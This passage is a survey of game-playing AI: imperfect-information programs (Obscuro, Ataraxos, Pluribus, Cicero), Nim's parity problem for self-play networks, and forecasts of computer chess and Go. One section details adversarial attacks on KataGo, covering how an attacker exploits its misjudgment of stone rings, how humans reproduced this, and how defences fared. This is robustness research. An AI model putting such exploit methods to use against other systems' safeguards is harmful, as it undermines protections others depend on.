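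*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program that plays this game. Obscuro lists every position consistent with its observations, but considers only a random sample of up to a few hundred at a time. It builds a game tree from the sample, computes an approximate equilibrium, uses that equilibrium to choose where to add positions, and repeats. It ignores a position if it can deduce that the opponent knows Obscuro has ruled it out. This could in theory discard an important position, but it works well in practice.

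Obscuro beat the top-ranked human player 16–4 in fast games and won 97 of 100 games against weaker players, on ordinary consumer hardware. It judged positions with Stockfish 14's evaluation function, which was designed for games where both players can see the whole board. When the researchers replaced this function with a simple formula that counted pieces and visible squares, the original version scored 82% against the weakened one. Much of what makes a position good in ordinary chess evidently still matters when players can't see the whole board. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that a game less like chess might need its own evaluation function, and that in larger games a program couldn't list all the possible positions.

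### Ataraxos and Stratego

Stratego needed a method that never lists the possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden ranks. Players take turns moving pieces on a 10-by-10 board, trying to capture the enemy flag. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players reveal the ranks, and normally the lower-ranked piece leaves the board. DeepMind had spent years and millions of dollars' worth of computation on the game without surpassing the best human players.

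*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that did pass them. It learned by playing against itself, starting with no knowledge of strategy. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them.

When players hide information, ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. Sokota and colleagues prevented this with regularisation, here a penalty for straying too far from random play. They also limited how much each round of training could change the strategy. At first the penalty was strong and the changes were large, so the program improved quickly without swinging between extremes. Both then shrank during training. When the researchers reduced the penalty too fast, the program made rapid early progress, but its play became predictable, it stopped improving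 and opponents could often exploit it.

They then trained a third network, the belief network, to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. The self-play games provided the right answers, because the computer had a record of where every piece was. The network guesses one piece at a time, basing each guess partly on the earlier ones, so it can produce a plausible arrangement without considering the other 10^33. This is somewhat like the way a person who guesses that the piece in the corner is the flag then expects bombs around it.

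To choose a move, Ataraxos does the following:

1. It uses the belief network to draw a sample of arrangements that the opponent might have.
2. For each possible move, it plays on from these positions, with the move network choosing for both sides.
3. It stops after up to 40 plies and averages the network's estimates of who will win.
4. It makes the moves with better averages somewhat more likely than the network had made them, and then picks a move at random with the new probabilities.

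Always choosing the move with the highest average would make the program predictable, like the one that always guesses heads. Step 4 avoids this by making the same kind of limited change as in training, so each search works like one more training step for the current decision. The whole procedure took about 1.3 seconds per move.

In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion with more major titles than any other Stratego player, winning 15, losing 1 and drawing 4. Strong Stratego players have to randomise and take risks, so they lose to weaker players more often than strong chess players do. Nobody had won by such a margin at this level before. Niemeijer also had the advantage of playing over three weeks and knowing that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could look for weaknesses and try them again. At the world championship that August, Ataraxos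 won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

Training cost a few thousand dollars, about one five-hundredth of the computing cost of DeepMind's attempt. It used 16 graphics processors for a week and four more for four days, and took about one-thirtieth as many self-play games as DeepMind's. Versions of the program also beat three of the four top-ranked players at Barrage, a form of Stratego with eight pieces a side, and the best earlier programs at dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third.

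### Generals.io

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a similar result with even simpler methods. In the online game Generals.io, each player spreads a growing army over a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells and tries to capture the enemy's general. Players see only their own cells and those next to them. They move simultaneously every half second, so neither player knows the other's current move.

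The program learned only from wins and losses against its current self. It doesn't search and has no separate network for guessing what is hidden, but one part of its network seems to track the enemy general. After the armies had met but before the general was in view, this part pointed to the right 3-by-3 block of cells on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for random guessing.

Random players seldom find the enemy general on a full-sized map, so at first the program had hardly any wins to learn from. Go doesn't have this problem because the board fills up and someone always wins. The researchers solved the problem by starting the generals a few cells apart and increasing the distance as the program improved.

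After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program came first in ten consecutive weekly rankings of two-player games. It beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18. Each turn lasted only half a second, so some of its advantage may have come from speed. But it ran on a laptop at the same pace as its opponents, so it could not win by making more moves.

### How much perfect information was worth

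These results show that a program can beat the best people without perfect information. They are still consistent with the weaker claim that perfect information made the job easier, because it lets a program search from the current position without considering other parts of the game. Kubíček and colleagues date the first real-time search of this kind in games with hidden information to 2006, more than half a century after Shannon proposed it for chess.

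It is harder to say how many years hidden information delayed computers. Two-player no-limit hold'em has about as many decision points as Go, and Libratus won its match only ten months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Stratego took another eight years. But Go and chess had attracted far more programmers, and the Stratego program Ataraxos used hardware and training methods that didn't exist in 2016, so we can't determine the effect of hidden information from these dates alone.

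The programs for games with hidden information still relied on exact rules that a computer could apply quickly. The simulator for Stratego processes millions of moves a second, and the one for Generals.io processes over 40 million turns a second. Every game also ended with a clear result. Sokota and colleagues expect their method to work on many practical problems, but only those for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. For Stratego, the rulebook contained everything needed to build one.

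### Dice and expected values

Chance causes much less trouble than hidden information if everyone sees the outcome. The value of a position before a roll is the average of the values after each possible roll, weighted by probability:

V(p) = sum over all rolls r of P(r) × V(p after r)

Near the end of a backgammon game, a player about to roll has one piece left, six steps from the finish, and the opponent will certainly finish on the next turn. Of the 36 ways two dice can land, 27 move the piece far enough (a double moves it twice the total shown). If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, the position is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5 on average.

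In chess, minimax depends only on the order of the evaluation function's scores, so a program that squared all its positive scores would choose the same moves. In a game with dice, the program averages scores over the possible rolls, so their sizes matter too. Suppose one move leads to a position with a score of 3, and another leads to a score of 0 or 5 with equal chances. The first move is better, by an average of 3 to 2.5, but squaring the scores would make the second look better, by 12.5 to 9. Backgammon programs therefore need scores that are proportional to the chance of winning, which TD-Gammon's network learned to estimate.

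Dice also make deep search slow. There are 21 different rolls and around 20 ways to play a typical one, so each ply multiplies the number of positions by about 400, more than in Go. Backgammon programs usually look only a few plies ahead and rely on their evaluation function. This was enough because people can't calculate far ahead when dice are involved either, and because programs could learn a good evaluation function.

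Luck makes it harder to tell which player is better. Moravčík and colleagues note that even 80,000 hands of poker may not separate two players of clearly different strength. To test their program, DeepStack, they used a correction that estimates how lucky each deal was and subtracts it. This reduced the typical error by 85%, as much as playing about 44 times as many hands would, so a match of 3,000 hands was enough to show that DeepStack was better than most of its opponents.

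### Why minimax loses its guarantee with more players

With a third player, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player won't lose on average, even if nothing is hidden. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol play a game that one of them will win, and Bob has the last move. He can no longer win, but he can decide whether Ann or Carol does. Both moves are equally good for Bob, so backward induction can't determine which he will choose, or whether Ann's position is won or lost. This can't happen with only two players, because two results that are equally good for Bob are also equally good for Ann.

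A program could assume that all the other players are working against it. This gives a result it can rely on, but the result is usually far too pessimistic, and the program may reject moves that would help both itself and another player.

Aiming for an equilibrium doesn't solve the problem. Brown and Sandholm give the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and tries to be as far from the others as possible. Three players are in equilibrium whenever they are a third of the ring apart, which can happen in infinitely many ways. In one, Ann stands at 0 degrees, Bob at 120 and Carol at 240. In another, Ann stands at 100, Bob at 220 and Carol at 340. If Ann follows the first plan and Carol the second, they end up 20 degrees apart, although each has chosen her part of an equilibrium.

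Pluribus had no guarantee of this kind, so its designers aimed to beat people. It computed its blueprint by self-play in eight days, using about $144 of computing. Facebook AI reports that, with chips valued at a dollar each, Pluribus won about $5 per hand against five professionals at a time, or around $1,000 an hour. Poker is probably one of the easier games with more than two players, because the rules forbid players to team up and most players fold early, so the big decisions often involve only two people.

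### Partners and human conventions

Diplomacy is harder in this respect because players need help to do well. All armies are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support, often from another country. Players have to judge who will keep a promise and what others will see as a threat, which they can't work out from the rules.

A version of Diplomacy without negotiation shows the effect of adding players. Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook trained a program for it using only self-play. The program became better than people at a two-player version, but with seven players it learned a way of playing that was incompatible with that of programs trained on human games. It may have played well against copies of itself, but it had learned to expect their behavior, and human players behave differently.

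Their later Diplomacy programs also learned by self-play, but with a penalty for moves that people would be unlikely to make. Ataraxos has a similar penalty, but it favors random play rather than human play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two of the Diplomacy programs finished first and third in the ratings. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played the full game, negotiating in English, and scored more than twice the human average over 40 online games. Its training used records of how people play and talk, which chess programs don't need.

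The same difficulty arises in cooperative games. In the card game Hanabi, players share one score and hold their cards facing outward, so each player sees everyone's cards except their own. They may give only a few hints, such as which of a partner's cards are red. Good players agree on what a hint means beyond its literal content. "This card is red" might mean "play it now" or "keep it for later", and either convention works if both partners use it.

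Sokota and colleagues report record scores for Ataraxos with two to five players. But a program that scores well with copies of itself may not play well with an unfamiliar partner. Hengyuan Hu, one of the researchers behind Ataraxos, tested this with colleagues in 2020, using an earlier program. It scored about 24 points out of 25 when paired with its own copy, but below 3 when paired with a version trained again from a different random start.

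Each version had developed its own private code. Hu and colleagues got much better results by secretly swapping the colour names for one partner during training, so that one partner's "red" might be the other's "blue". A code that gave a special meaning to one colour then stopped working, and the programs had to find conventions that a stranger might also find.

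## Where the methods fail despite perfect information

Nim is a two-player game with no dice and no hidden information, and a child can learn to play it perfectly. Yet when two researchers trained a program on Nim in much the same way as DeepMind had trained AlphaZero, its networks learned almost nothing useful about the version with seven heaps. By contrast, programs have learned to play poker and Stratego better than people, even though those games hide information.

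### Nim and its exact solution

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. The players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an impartial game, which means that the same moves are available whoever's turn it is. Chess is not impartial, because White can't move the black pieces.

Charles Bouton published a complete solution to Nim in 1901. It uses the heap sizes written in binary, with columns for 8, 4, 2 and 1. If every column contains an even number of 1s, the player to move is losing. Otherwise, that player can win by making the number of 1s in every column even. The table applies this to heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9.

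| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 (odd) | 2 (even) | 1 (odd) | 5 (odd) |

Only the heap of 9 has a 1 in the 8s column, so the winning move must come from that heap. Flipping its digits in the three columns with an odd number of 1s turns 1001 into 0010, which is 2. Taking 7 counters from this heap is therefore the only winning move.

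The rule works because a move changes exactly one heap. If all the columns are even, any move makes at least one of them odd. If some are odd, the player can make them all even by picking a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and changing its digit in every odd column. The leftmost changed digit goes from 1 to 0, so the heap gets smaller, as the rules require. An empty board has only even columns, so the player who keeps making them even will take the last counter.

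Mathematicians write the result as a binary number called the nim-sum, with a 1 for each odd column and a 0 for each even one. Here it is 1011. Nim is also central to the theory of impartial games. By the Sprague–Grundy theorem, every position in a finite impartial game where the last player to move wins is equivalent to a single Nim heap.

### Training a program on Nim

In 2017 the logician Harvey Friedman asked in *AI Challenge* whether a computer could discover perfect play at Nim without being given the strategy. Zhou and Riis (2022) tested this in *Impartial Games* with a program that, like AlphaZero, learned by self-play and Monte Carlo tree search.

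The first games began with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and later ones added a heap of 11 and another of 13. The program used an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that processes its input one item at a time and stores information from earlier items. The memory layer had 128 units and fed both a policy output and a value output. The input represented each counter as a 1, or as a 0 once a player had removed it, and separated the heaps with a marker.

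| Heaps | Possible positions | Search trials per move | Positions tested | Value network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | All | About 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | 10,000 | Just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | 10,000 | About 50% |

These are tiny games. A laptop could solve even the largest by backward induction in seconds.

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because most Nim positions are won for the player to move. Only 384 of the 3,840 positions in the five-heap game are lost, so labeling every position as won would also be right 90% of the time. The policy network's choice of moves is better evidence. It picked a winning move much more often than random choice would with five heaps, but did hardly any better than random with seven.

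In the position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the policy network gave a 97.4% probability to taking 8 counters from the last heap. The winning move is to take 7, and taking 8 lets the opponent win by removing the whole heap of 3. The value network correctly rated taking 8 as a losing move, but in more than four million trials the search tried the winning move only about nine times.

Search did correct the policy network in a six-heap position where the network was less sure of a wrong move. The winning move's share of the trials rose from 0.3% after 1,024 trials to 54% after 65,536 and 99% after four million.

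At the start of the seven-heap game, the policy network rated all 49 moves about equally, and the value network rated the resulting positions as close to even. Taking 7 from the heap of 11 and taking 11 from the heap of 13 are both winning moves, but each received about 1% of four million trials, less than an even share among the 49 moves. Zhou and Riis list taking 7 from the heap of 9 as a third winning move, but by Bouton's rule the number to take from that heap is 3.

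The programs nevertheless kept improving against their own earlier versions, although the seven-heap program's Elo rating levelled off after about 420 rounds of training. Someone looking only at the ratings would have seen progress for most of that time.

### Why a partly correct answer is no help

Zhou and Riis attribute the failure to parity, which is whether a number is odd or even. Parity depends on every item in a count, so someone who has checked all but one of the digits in a column still can't tell whether the number of 1s is odd.

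Suppose no heap in a game of Nim has more than 15 counters, and one heap is hidden and equally likely to have any size from 0 to 15. Exactly one of those sixteen sizes makes all the binary columns even, which means the player to move is losing. The chance of that is 1 in 16 whatever the other heaps are, so seeing them doesn't change it. In chess, by contrast, a player who is a queen ahead on the visible part of the board is probably still winning if one corner is covered. Seeing most of a Go board likewise gives a fair idea of who is ahead.

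This difference matters because networks learn by small improvements. A chess network that has learned only that queens are valuable already predicts results better than chance, and it can learn about rooks next. A Nim network that handles all but one of the heaps correctly gains nothing from that knowledge. Nim has an exact evaluation function that is easy to compute, but it lacks the rough, partly correct ones that chess programs started from.

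Self-play also mislabels some positions because players make mistakes later in the game. Chess networks can average these errors out over similar positions, but in Nim, positions that differ by a single counter can have opposite values. Zhou and Riis studied such errors separately in *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) and found that even a modest share of wrong labels reduced a network to guessing the parity of moderately long strings of digits.

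### Whether a different network would succeed

The program was small, so the failure might be due to its design. It ran at most 100 trials per move, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 1,600. Its network received the heaps in a fixed order, although order doesn't matter in Nim, and had to derive the binary digits from individual counters. Zhou and Riis acknowledge that they tried few alternatives, and say they wanted to diagnose a difficulty rather than prove that the method can't work.

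In one of two further experiments with five heaps, they replaced the network with a table that stored every position separately. Move accuracy reached about 80%, roughly twice the network's, so self-play had produced enough information to learn from. But a table can't generalize to new positions, so it wouldn't help in a large game.

In the other experiment, each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time to outlast the opponent. The network learned this within ten rounds of training. That fits the parity explanation, but "always take one" is an easy rule anyway, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of parity.

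Networks can learn the nim-sum if training gives them more help. A mailing-list post by Shipman (2017), *NIM/Deep Learning*, reports an experiment by the deep-learning specialist John Schulman. Schulman gave recurrent networks the heaps one at a time in binary, along with the correct answers. Two designs learned the nim-sum of up to ten heaps, each with up to 31 counters. Schulman saw no fundamental reason self-play couldn't work too, but expected it to need a huge number of games. Shipman objected that supplying the heaps in binary was cheating, since it gives away much of the solution.

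A network can also play Nim perfectly without learning anything. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes one whose weights come directly from the known rule. It is correct in all 512 positions with three heaps of up to seven counters.

Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, looked for changes that make the problem easier, such as showing the network the previous position as well as the current one. Suppose a player has left an even number of 1s in every binary column and the opponent then reduces a heap from 13 to 6. In binary, 1101 becomes 0110. The digits change in the 8s, 2s and 1s columns, so those columns now have an odd number of 1s. The network can find them by comparing that heap before and after the move, without counting the digits in the other heaps.

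Riis tested this on positions with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, using a million examples with correct answers. A network given only the current position found a winning move about 8% of the time. With the previous position added, the success rate was 54% after 23 passes through the training data and 99.998% after 178. At 54%, nearly all the mistakes were in the 1s column alone, so the network seems to have learned the other columns first.

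An ordinary network scored low without the previous position, even though the test involved no search, no mistaken game results and no conversion to binary, so these can't explain the low score. Schulman's results, on a smaller problem, suggest that a recurrent network might do better.

Riis also found a way to make playouts informative. If both players always take a single counter, the first player takes the last one exactly when the total is odd, so you can tell from the winner whether the 1s column is odd. Three similar rules do the same for the other columns. A network trained to imitate all four rules correctly classified 2,000 test positions as won or lost. But Riis derived the rules from the known solution, and the network with two positions needed examples in which the opponent had just moved from a lost position. Riis leaves open whether self-play could discover any of this.

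### Chess positions that Leela misjudged

Chess players sometimes face small versions of the same problem, usually in endgames where whoever has to move loses. The result may then depend on which player runs out of harmless pawn moves first. Zhou and Riis tested an older, convolutional network from Leela Chess Zero on a position of this kind, where the pawns on one side of the board act like two small Nim heaps.

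In one chess position, White wins by advancing the c-pawn one square. Leela's policy network gave this move a probability of 20.7% and a losing a-pawn move 50.4%. But its value network gave White a 90.3% chance of winning after the c-pawn move, so the search switched to that move almost immediately. Parity problems in chess tend to be small enough for search to solve.

In another position, White could force mate in two by giving up the queen. The policy network assigned a probability of 60.7% to a knight move and 16.0% to the queen move. The search found the mate after examining 15 positions.

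Leela missed a forced mate in a position from a game against Stockfish. White could mate in five moves, beginning with a quiet rook move to c2. Leela's policy network preferred a rook check and ranked the correct move second, at 16.5%. After searching more than a million positions, Leela still hadn't found the mate, which an alpha-beta program would normally find almost instantly. The first move had a fair probability, so the trouble probably lay further along the line. This failure can be explained without parity, because averaging the results of a search can overlook a forced win even with a strong network.

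### How a weak program beat KataGo

Go programs make a more serious kind of mistake, which an opponent can cause starting from an empty board. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by self-play, with training equivalent to over 15,000 days on one graphics processor.

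The attacking program started from random play and trained only against fixed copies of KataGo. During its search, it used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the weights. It first played early versions that didn't search, then stronger versions with more and more search.

In the first successful attack, KataGo would pass while the attacker still had stones inside KataGo's territory, the attacker would pass too, and the game would end. Under the rules KataGo was using, those stones counted as alive, so the attacker won on points. The attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, but a simple rule against passing too early stopped it completely.

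Wang and colleagues added that rule and trained a new attacker, which found a weakness in how KataGo evaluates groups. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the stones.

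| KataGo's search trials per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 trials per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players in normal games. Ten million trials take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer, so more search is not a practical solution. The attacker used only 600 trials per move.

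The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that such cycles shrink among very strong players, but this one includes a program far stronger than any human.

People can exploit the same weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a strong player on the research team, studied the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on the Go server KGS. He also won after giving the program nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would practically never lose. A 5-kyu amateur also reported beating a program this way, according to the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*.

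Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which also play better than people. Human players have used the method against these two programs, as well as against FineArt and Sai.

### Attempts to defend against the attack

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of self-play games started from these positions, later rising to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a KataGo network that used only 32 trials per move. After more training against the new networks, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 trials per move.

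In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later KataGo networks and two defences of their own. The first defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained to beat the new KataGo. The second defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local test that fails on large rings.

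The table gives results for several attackers, including one from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. All of them attack rings of stones.

| Defence | Attacker | KataGo's trials per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
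| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | From the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped somewhat. The new attacker in the nine-round experiment almost stopped winning once KataGo searched more. But it had needed less than 5% of the computation used to train its opponent, and KataGo at 512 trials is still stronger than any person in ordinary games. Each defence worked well against attacks KataGo had trained on, but much less well against variations in details that make little difference to a human defender, such as the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it.

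The transformer's losses suggest that convolution isn't the main cause. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network with both convolutional and transformer layers evaluated rings and ladders better than a purely convolutional one. Tseng and colleagues note that the mixed network was still vulnerable to some ring positions.

The researchers suspect self-play instead. Two copies of the same program misjudge the safety of a ring in the same way, so neither is likely to attack one. Training can then continue for years without producing the games that would correct the mistake. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them, which limited how many kinds of attack KataGo could train against.

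KataGo has at least one weakness besides rings. Another attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 trials by getting KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo then needed to recapture a stone, but the rule against repeating a position prevented it, and a group it had considered dead survived. KataGo made this mistake even though its input marks the moves that the rule forbids. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more.

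### Playing well from the start and playing well everywhere

Zhou and Riis distinguish between a champion, which gets the best possible result from the usual starting position against any opponent, and an expert, which finds the best move in every legal position. A champion can avoid positions it would play badly. The distinction resembles the one between weakly and strongly solving a game.

Nim provides an extreme example. Suppose the game starts with one heap of 2 counters and 100 heaps of 1. The first player can win by taking the heap of 2. After that, each move removes one heap, so no later choice affects the result. A program that moves first can therefore win every game from this start by memorising one move, without learning to tell odd numbers from even ones. It would need to tell them apart to play from a position with the heap of 2 and an unknown number of single counters.

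Zhou and Riis used Elo ratings to measure whether the program was a champion, but it played only its own earlier versions. KataGo lost games that began from an ordinary empty board, so by their definition it isn't a champion, let alone an expert. Adam Gleave, a member of both Go research teams, told Scientific American that whether to keep calling such programs superhuman was a question worth wrestling with. KataGo is far better than people against opponents who try to play good Go, and an amateur who could easily beat the attacking program would have almost no chance against KataGo.

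## Why the games looked harder than they were, and what they predicted about other tasks

The Go program KataGo analyzes ordinary fights far better than any amateur, but it often misses threats to capture a ring of stones, even when an amateur can see them. How hard a game is depends on who is playing it, and people who made forecasts about computer chess and Go often judged by how hard the games were for people.

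### Forecasts about chess and Go

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Apparent assumption | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, AI researchers | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Rules of thumb like those people use will be enough | It took 40 years |
| 1968 | David Levy, chess master | No program will beat Levy in a match within ten years | Progress will stay slow | Levy won the bet in 1978, then lost to Deep Thought in 1989 |
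| 1979 | Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist | A program that can beat anyone at chess will have general intelligence | The best chess draws on the whole mind | Deep Blue could only play chess |
| 1997 | Piet Hut, astrophysicist | Go may take a hundred years or longer | Go needs human-like judgement | It took 19 years |
| 1997 | John Tromp, computer scientist and Go player | No program will beat Tromp at Go by the end of 2010 | Progress will stay slow | Tromp won the bet, then lost to Zen in 2012 |
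| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu, designer of Deep Blue's chips | A champion-level Go machine is possible within ten years | Deep Blue's kind of search will work for Go | It took nine years, with a different kind of search |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom, author of Crazy Stone | Go will take perhaps ten more years | Tree search will keep improving gradually | It took two years |

Levy and Tromp forecast only how fast programs would improve over a fixed period, and both won their bets. Hofstadter, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, made a claim about the kind of mind a champion needs. He imagined a program that would decline a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. George Johnson, who interviewed Hut for *The New York Times*, likewise wrote that a computer's victory over a Go champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing.

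The mathematician I. J. Good made a better prediction in a 1965 article, *The Mystery of Go*. He expected Go to be harder than chess for computers because its principles were more mysterious. He wrote that a programmer would have to formalise those principles or design a program that learns. Nobody managed to formalise them, and half a century later AlphaGo succeeded by learning.

People remember these forecasts because they were bold or because money was at stake, so the forecasts aren't a fair sample of expert opinion. Still, Hsu's shows that someone can be right about a date for the wrong reason.

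### How strong players choose a move

Adriaan de Groot, whose counts of legal moves Shannon used, asked chess players of different strengths to think aloud about unfamiliar positions. He published the results in Dutch in 1946 and in English as *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1965). Grandmasters chose better moves than weaker experts, but they didn't consider many more moves or look much further ahead. Players seldom examined more than about a hundred positions before choosing a move, while Deep Blue examined billions.

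De Groot also showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. The strongest players got nearly every piece right, while weaker ones forgot many.

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon tested whether masters simply have better memories. After five seconds with a position from a real game, a master placed about 16 pieces correctly, a good club player 8 and a beginner 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the beginner. Chase and Simon concluded that the master recognised familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and remembered each group as one item. Later estimates put the number of chunks a master knows at between 10,000 and 100,000.

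A chunk can also remind a player of a suitable move, which would explain how good moves come to mind so quickly. Fernand Gobet and Simon tested this in 1996 with results from Garry Kasparov's exhibitions against four to eight strong players at once. He had a fraction of the usual time for each move but played only about 100 rating points below his normal strength.

Other researchers think this underrates calculation. Guillermo Campitelli and Gobet gave players harder positions in 2004 and found that stronger players searched more and deeper. De Groot's positions may not have required much search. Chase and Simon's experiment had three players, and later work found that masters remember even random positions slightly better than weaker players do, perhaps because a few familiar groups of pieces occur by chance.

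The studies still help to explain the pessimism. If a master relies on tens of thousands of patterns and can't list them, writing a program that plays like a master looks hopeless. But a program only has to choose good moves, and in chess it could use search in place of most of the patterns. Search couldn't replace them in Go, where programs became strong enough to match masters only when neural networks learned patterns of their own.

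### Moravec's argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a more general explanation in *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that computers could already play checkers and do well on intelligence tests, but had great difficulty seeing and moving as well as a one-year-old child.

Hans Moravec argued that evolution made animals good at seeing, moving and catching things over hundreds of millions of years, because those that did these badly tended to die. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so evolution has had little time to improve it. The older tasks seem easy because people do them with huge amounts of specialised brain tissue and no noticeable effort, whereas reasoning seems hard because it is slow and takes effort. A machine has not inherited any of these skills, so it is easier to build one that matches people's improvised skill at chess than one that matches their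 highly refined skill at clearing a table.

Moravec later compared human abilities to a landscape that rising computer power slowly floods. He put arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and hand–eye coordination and social interaction near the peaks.

This argument supports the premise that human play was a beatable standard, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests. People notice tasks that are easy for them and hard for machines, or the reverse, because these are surprising. They overlook tasks that are easy for both, such as telling day from night, or hard for both, such as forecasting the weather a month ahead. A fair test would need a list of tasks chosen by someone who didn't know how machines did on them.

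The idea that skills which evolved earlier are harder for computers doesn't perfectly fit the order of events either. Recognising objects is an ancient skill, yet a network did well at it a year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. In February 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* that the network had made 4.94% errors on a standard test with 1,000 categories of image. The usual figure for a person was 5.1%, but that came mainly from one person, and many of the categories were breeds of dog, which favoured the network. The network had learned from over a million labelled pictures, and having such examples may matter more than the age of the skill. Language is another exception, since it evolved recently but was much harder for computers than chess.

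Chess is also less separate from evolutionarily older skills, such as seeing, than Moravec's argument implies. In 2011 Merim Bilalić and colleagues found that a brain area known for its role in recognising faces responded more strongly to chess positions in experts than in novices. If masters reuse brain areas that evolved for seeing, human skill at chess doesn't come from abstract reasoning alone.

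A competing explanation, which doesn't involve evolution, is that chess has exact rules. A program can play a million games overnight and learn the correct result of each. Nobody can write down the complete rules for clearing a table, and when a robot learning to do it drops a plate, a person has to clean up. Both explanations imply that chess should be easier for a computer than clearing a table, so computers' early success at chess doesn't favor either one.

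### A game designed to resist computers

After Deep Blue's victory, the computer engineer Omar Syed wanted a game that people could learn easily but programs would play badly. Syed and his young son Aamir designed Arimaa in 2002 for an ordinary chessboard. Each player has an elephant, a camel, two horses, two dogs, two cats and eight rabbits, and wins mainly by getting a rabbit to the far side of the board. Stronger animals can push, pull or immobilise weaker ones. An animal on one of the four trap squares is removed unless another of its player's pieces is next to it.

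Like chess, Arimaa has perfect information, no dice and two opposed players, but Syed designed two of its rules to hinder the methods chess programs use. Players choose how to arrange their pieces at the start, in any of 64,864,800 ways for each side, so a program can't rely on a book of openings. Each turn consists of up to four steps, which the player can divide among several pieces, so a typical position allows about 17,000 turns. Looking one turn ahead for each side means examining about 300 million possibilities, compared with about 1,200 in chess.

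Syed offered a $10,000 prize for a program that could beat three strong human players in separate matches, on ordinary hardware, before 2020. People won every challenge from 2004 to 2014. In 2015 a program called Sharp won all three matches and seven of the nine games.

David Wu, who later wrote KataGo, described his program Sharp in *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program* (2015). Sharp used alpha-beta search and an evaluation function that Wu largely designed by hand. A formula trained on strong players' games ranked the possible turns, so the program could skip most of them.

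Thirteen years is a substantial delay, but its cause is hard to determine. Few people wrote Arimaa programs or played the game, and even the best players had at most 13 years of experience, whereas Go players can draw on centuries of it. Arimaa is good evidence that an enormous number of possible moves isn't enough by itself to keep computers from beating the best players. It doesn't test Moravec's explanation against the one based on exact rules, because people have no evolved skill at Arimaa and its rules are as exact as those of chess.

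### How far ahead Go programs are

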